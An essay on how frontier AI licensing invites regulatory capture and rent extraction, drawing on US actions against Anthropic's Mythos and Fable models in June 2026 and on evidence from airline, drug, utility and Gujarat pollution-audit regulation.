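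The most a firm would pay to end a threat depends on how likely the official is to carry it out (*q*), how many days the firm would wait for relief (*d*), and how much profit it would lose each day (*m*):

value of the threat = q × d × m

Suppose a suspended model would cost its developer $10 million a day.

| Officials' power | *q* | *d* | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published rules, slow appeal | 0.5 | 90 | $450 million |
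| Published rules, slow appeal | 0.1 | 90 | $90 million |
| No published rules, fast appeal | 0.5 | 10 | $50 million |
| Published rules, fast appeal | 0.1 | 10 | $10 million |

These amounts are illustrative. Published rules protect only a developer that obeys them, since officials can still credibly threaten one that doesn't. Officials can also gain more by threatening a more profitable firm, so a leading developer that won an entry barrier would have more for them to extract later.

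### What the government did in June 2026

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States had begun to license AI models without passing a law. When the White House blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he called this "informal, highly improvised, but a licensing regime nonetheless" (MindStudio, *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*). In *Leviathan Waking* (June 2026), he imagined a country that boasts of not licensing drugs, then bans one indefinitely when a few patients go to hospital. He complained that he had no text to analyse and no policy to criticise. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

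On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary review, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

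The two sides disagree about the reason. The administration said, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Amazon had warned of a way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

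The government's legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, yet it covered all foreign nationals. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its parameters. The Commerce Department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The letter also relied on a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used, according to an expert Reuters consulted.

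On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had delayed the full launch at the government's request. Four days later the department lifted all the controls on Anthropic's models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique, and had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

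Ball's description fits these events well. For 18 days Anthropic could not offer its best model to the public without official permission, and the department itself called its demand a license requirement. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. *What Should Be Done*, an essay published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concluded that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice made approval compulsory.

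The evidence for rent extraction is much weaker. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But Anthropic's known concessions concern security, and an honest regulator might have asked for all of them. Lutnick can bring the licence back, which would let an official demand more later, but there is no public evidence that anyone has.

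### Unwritten rules and written ones

The administration never gave the public a rule for judging its treatment of Anthropic. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in early August the administration showed a draft of its review framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the unknowns. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

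Security concerns could partly justify the secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability might help hackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But the secrecy also helps companies that attended the meeting. They can prepare for the government's requirements while a newcomer has to guess, so a secret rule can become an entry barrier even if nobody intended one.

The June order gives a developer little protection from official pressure. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing under that section, but section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that section 3(c) doesn't mention export controls, and that a model designated as covered would be a strong candidate for them. Volunteering a model may therefore help the government identify something to restrict, while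 declining may look defiant.

If the licensing standard were written down, a rejected developer could compare its results with the standard and with earlier decisions. If the agency also had to publish its reasons, researchers and rivals could make the same comparison. An official who wanted a favour would then have to misapply a rule where others could notice.

Officials have abused written licences too. American Airlines admitted in 1973 that it had illegally given $55,000 of company money to President Nixon's re-election campaign. Its chairman, George Spater, said that Nixon's personal lawyer, who he knew also worked for a competing airline, had asked for a contribution. American was waiting for the Civil Aeronautics Board to approve a merger. The Board rejected it, so the money seems to have bought the airline nothing. The Board had statutes, hearings and published decisions, but its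 "public interest" standard was vague enough for Spater to worry about the result. A law that let officials block any AI model posing an "unacceptable risk" would leave developers with the same worry.

### Thresholds, criteria and deadlines

Coverage thresholds guard against entry-barrier capture by sparing small developers the cost of compliance. But a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, and it can also miss models at the frontier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that some thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He expected any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $500 million today would cost $5 million in two years, so a review every five years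 would come far too late.

American merger law offers a precedent for automatic updating. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, and since 2005 the main threshold has moved up or down each year with national income. It began at $50 million and had reached $126.4 million by 2025. No one has to lobby for the change. However, there is no comparable index of the danger from frontier AI, so an agency would have to use its judgement. Every scheduled review would then give developers a chance to influence the threshold. Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models. This avoids arguments over what counts as a new model, but if officials could choose which companies to regulate, they could threaten to add one to the list.

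Published criteria limit officials' discretion to favour or punish a firm, and deadlines limit the delays that hurt newcomers most. But evidence from drug regulation suggests that deadlines may also rush reviews. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Agency staff had disputed an earlier version of this finding, and harder cases may also take longer to decide, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to base deadlines on how long the tests take.

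Bargaining seems to have influenced the review period in the June order. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30. A statute could instead set a normal period for each kind of test and permit one extension if the agency publishes its reasons. The agency could also publish the standard for passing and the consequences of failing while keeping the test questions secret.

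### Courts and budgets

An appeal to a court protects developers from arbitrary officials only if it is quick. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the main statute that lets companies challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. Another Just Security article, on the executive order, predicted that courts would immediately stop a permit scheme without plausible statutory backing. Commerce claimed to have such backing for its order, which stayed in force until the department itself withdrew it.

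Slow appeals can also favour developers. If a court suspends every blocking order until it decides the case, a company with good lawyers could keep a dangerous model on sale for months. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A licensing law could similarly let an AI agency block a model at once, then give it two weeks to persuade a judge that its evidence justified a longer block. The judge would need technical help and would probably still defer to the government on national security.

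Independent funding guards against politicians who cut an agency's budget to weaken enforcement, or threaten to cut it to influence a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. The bureau's acting head had already declined to request new money. Independent funding therefore made it harder for opponents in Congress to cut the bureau's budget, but did not protect the bureau from a hostile leader.

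Fees from developers would spare taxpayers the cost but could make the agency dependent on its largest payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings institutions it supervised, which could switch to a different regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office's supervision in 2007, shortly before it collapsed. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI agency's budget, losing one would cut that budget by a fifth. A compulsory levy, owed whether or not the agency approves anything, would remove most of the pressure to please developers.

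### Advocates, cooling-off periods and expiry dates

A public advocate is an official who argues for an unorganised group before the regulator. Many American states have one for electricity customers. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states with an advocate. States that create advocates may already be tougher on utilities, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference.

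An advocate in frontier AI licensing would have at least two groups to represent. Customers and would-be entrants want cheap, quick approval, while people who could be harmed by a catastrophe may want more testing. A single advocate would have to choose between them, so a law might need one advocate for competition and another for safety. Both would need access to confidential test results, or the agency would still hear informed arguments mainly from developers. Politicians could also weaken an advocate by appointing someone sympathetic to the industry.

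Cooling-off periods address the favouritism towards future employers found among patent examiners. American federal law restricts senior officials from contacting their former agency for one year after they leave, and for many of them the rule applies only above a salary cutoff. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual number of salaries just below the cutoff. They estimated that about a third of regulators in agencies with broad regulatory powers and close contact with high-paying industries gave up roughly 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay below it.

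That is good evidence that officials value the jobs these rules restrict and will avoid a rule if they can. An AI agency should therefore apply its rule according to the decisions someone takes part in, regardless of their salary. This would shrink the pool of recruits, since a specialist would have to accept government pay and then a period away from the five companies where their skills are most valuable. Paying them during that period would help. Requiring them to sell their shares in developers would remove a separate motive to favor those companies without limiting their next job.

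Expiry dates are meant to end rules that have outlived their purpose, but they have rarely ended occupational licences. Many US states began to review these licences on a fixed schedule in the 1970s. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. People who already held licences had good reason to attend the reviews, while their potential competitors seldom attended.

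An expiry date can also invite rent extraction. Rebecca Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, argued that temporary tax provisions let politicians collect from the same beneficiaries at each renewal. If an AI licensing law had an expiry date, the leading developers might pay to keep an entry barrier or to let a strict rule lapse. Congress could reduce this leverage by keeping the law in force unless it votes for a change, while still requiring an independent review. That would help preserve safety duties but also make an outdated barrier harder to remove.

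### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The strongest evidence on any of these safeguards comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

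Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed rate from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, usually without the auditors knowing which ones would be checked. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, where few of the true readings were. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

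Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports probably led to these cuts because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant. The state adopted random assignment in 2015.

Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence of cause and effect. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants received them all together. An auditor paid from a central fund might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor whose work was checked might still misreport a reading to win next year's contract.

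AI evaluators have a conflict of interest when developers choose and pay them, as Illinois's audit requirement and Anthropic's June framework would allow. A law could make each developer pay into a common fund for evaluations, have the agency assign a qualified evaluator at random, and send some tests to a second team. If officials catch one false report in five, the penalty must exceed five times what the evaluator gains from lying to deter it. A ban on evaluating any developer could be a large enough penalty for a firm that does little other work.

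The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Engineers can measure the same chimney twice and expect similar readings, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A second team can at least rerun the recorded tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose invented results but not a badly chosen test. Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment useful. If only three firms can evaluate frontier models, each will evaluate the same developers repeatedly, and a developer could offer jobs to its evaluator's staff even if it no longer pays the firm.

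Randomness is less useful for deciding what to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another Gujarat experiment, in which the same four economists doubled inspections at some plants by adding mostly random visits, but pollution barely fell. They estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials knew which plants were likely to pollute the most. An AI agency would do better to choose evaluators by lottery but let its staff decide which models need the closest examination. That leaves officials with some power to harass a developer, which the courts would have to limit.

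### What could replace a government licence?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensing the regulators instead of the AI models. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show their methods would achieve them. Every covered developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Competition should encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay technical staff more than a government can. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations resemble this plan.

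Developers could capture a system of licensed private regulators by choosing the most lenient one, so the government would have to check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that fail. Checking results works better for frequent accidents than for rare catastrophes. A private regulator that missed a one-in-a-hundred-year danger would have a 90 per cent chance of looking successful for its first ten years. Officials could also extract favours from the private regulators, and a few large regulators might lobby against new competitors, as the leading developers could under an ordinary licence.

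The government can delegate too much, as it did in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and weakened oversight. The regulators Hadfield and Clark propose would be companies separate from the developers, which should help, but they would still depend on developers for revenue.

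Under Ball's voluntary plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) when users misuse their models. Ball thinks competing bodies would adapt faster than a central agency and could help developers share safety information without breaking antitrust law. Newcomers could enter the market without a certificate, so the entry barrier would be lower than under a compulsory licence.

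The least careful companies might gain the most from certification that protects them from lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer expects to lose $10 million a year in misuse lawsuits and a careless one $100 million. If certification costs $20 million a year, only the careless developer has reason to apply. A strict certifier would reject that developer or make it improve, but a lenient one would leave the public without good oversight or the lawsuits that might have replaced it. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, but developers seeking weak rules would have good reason to lobby against them.

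Liability alone, which Sacks prefers, gives officials far fewer favours to sell, because many judges and juries decide cases and no one needs permission to release a model. Its main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would bear only a twentieth of the cost, so they would have too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers might not cover the largest losses and could require tests that newcomers can't afford.

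Industries can also lobby for limits on liability. Companies would not build nuclear reactors without some protection, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident, initially at $560 million including government money. Powerful defendants can influence courts too. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argued that Americans turned to regulators in the early twentieth century partly because large companies had become too good at defeating lawsuits.

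A law that requires only disclosure gives officials even less power to extract favours and costs newcomers little. Developers can still capture it by choosing what to measure and describing the results vaguely. A legislature could require a common format and protect employees who expose false statements, as California's law does in part. But the Gujarat plants were already disclosing their emissions, through auditors whose precise-looking reports were wrong. Disclosure works better when someone the developer didn't choose can repeat the measurement.
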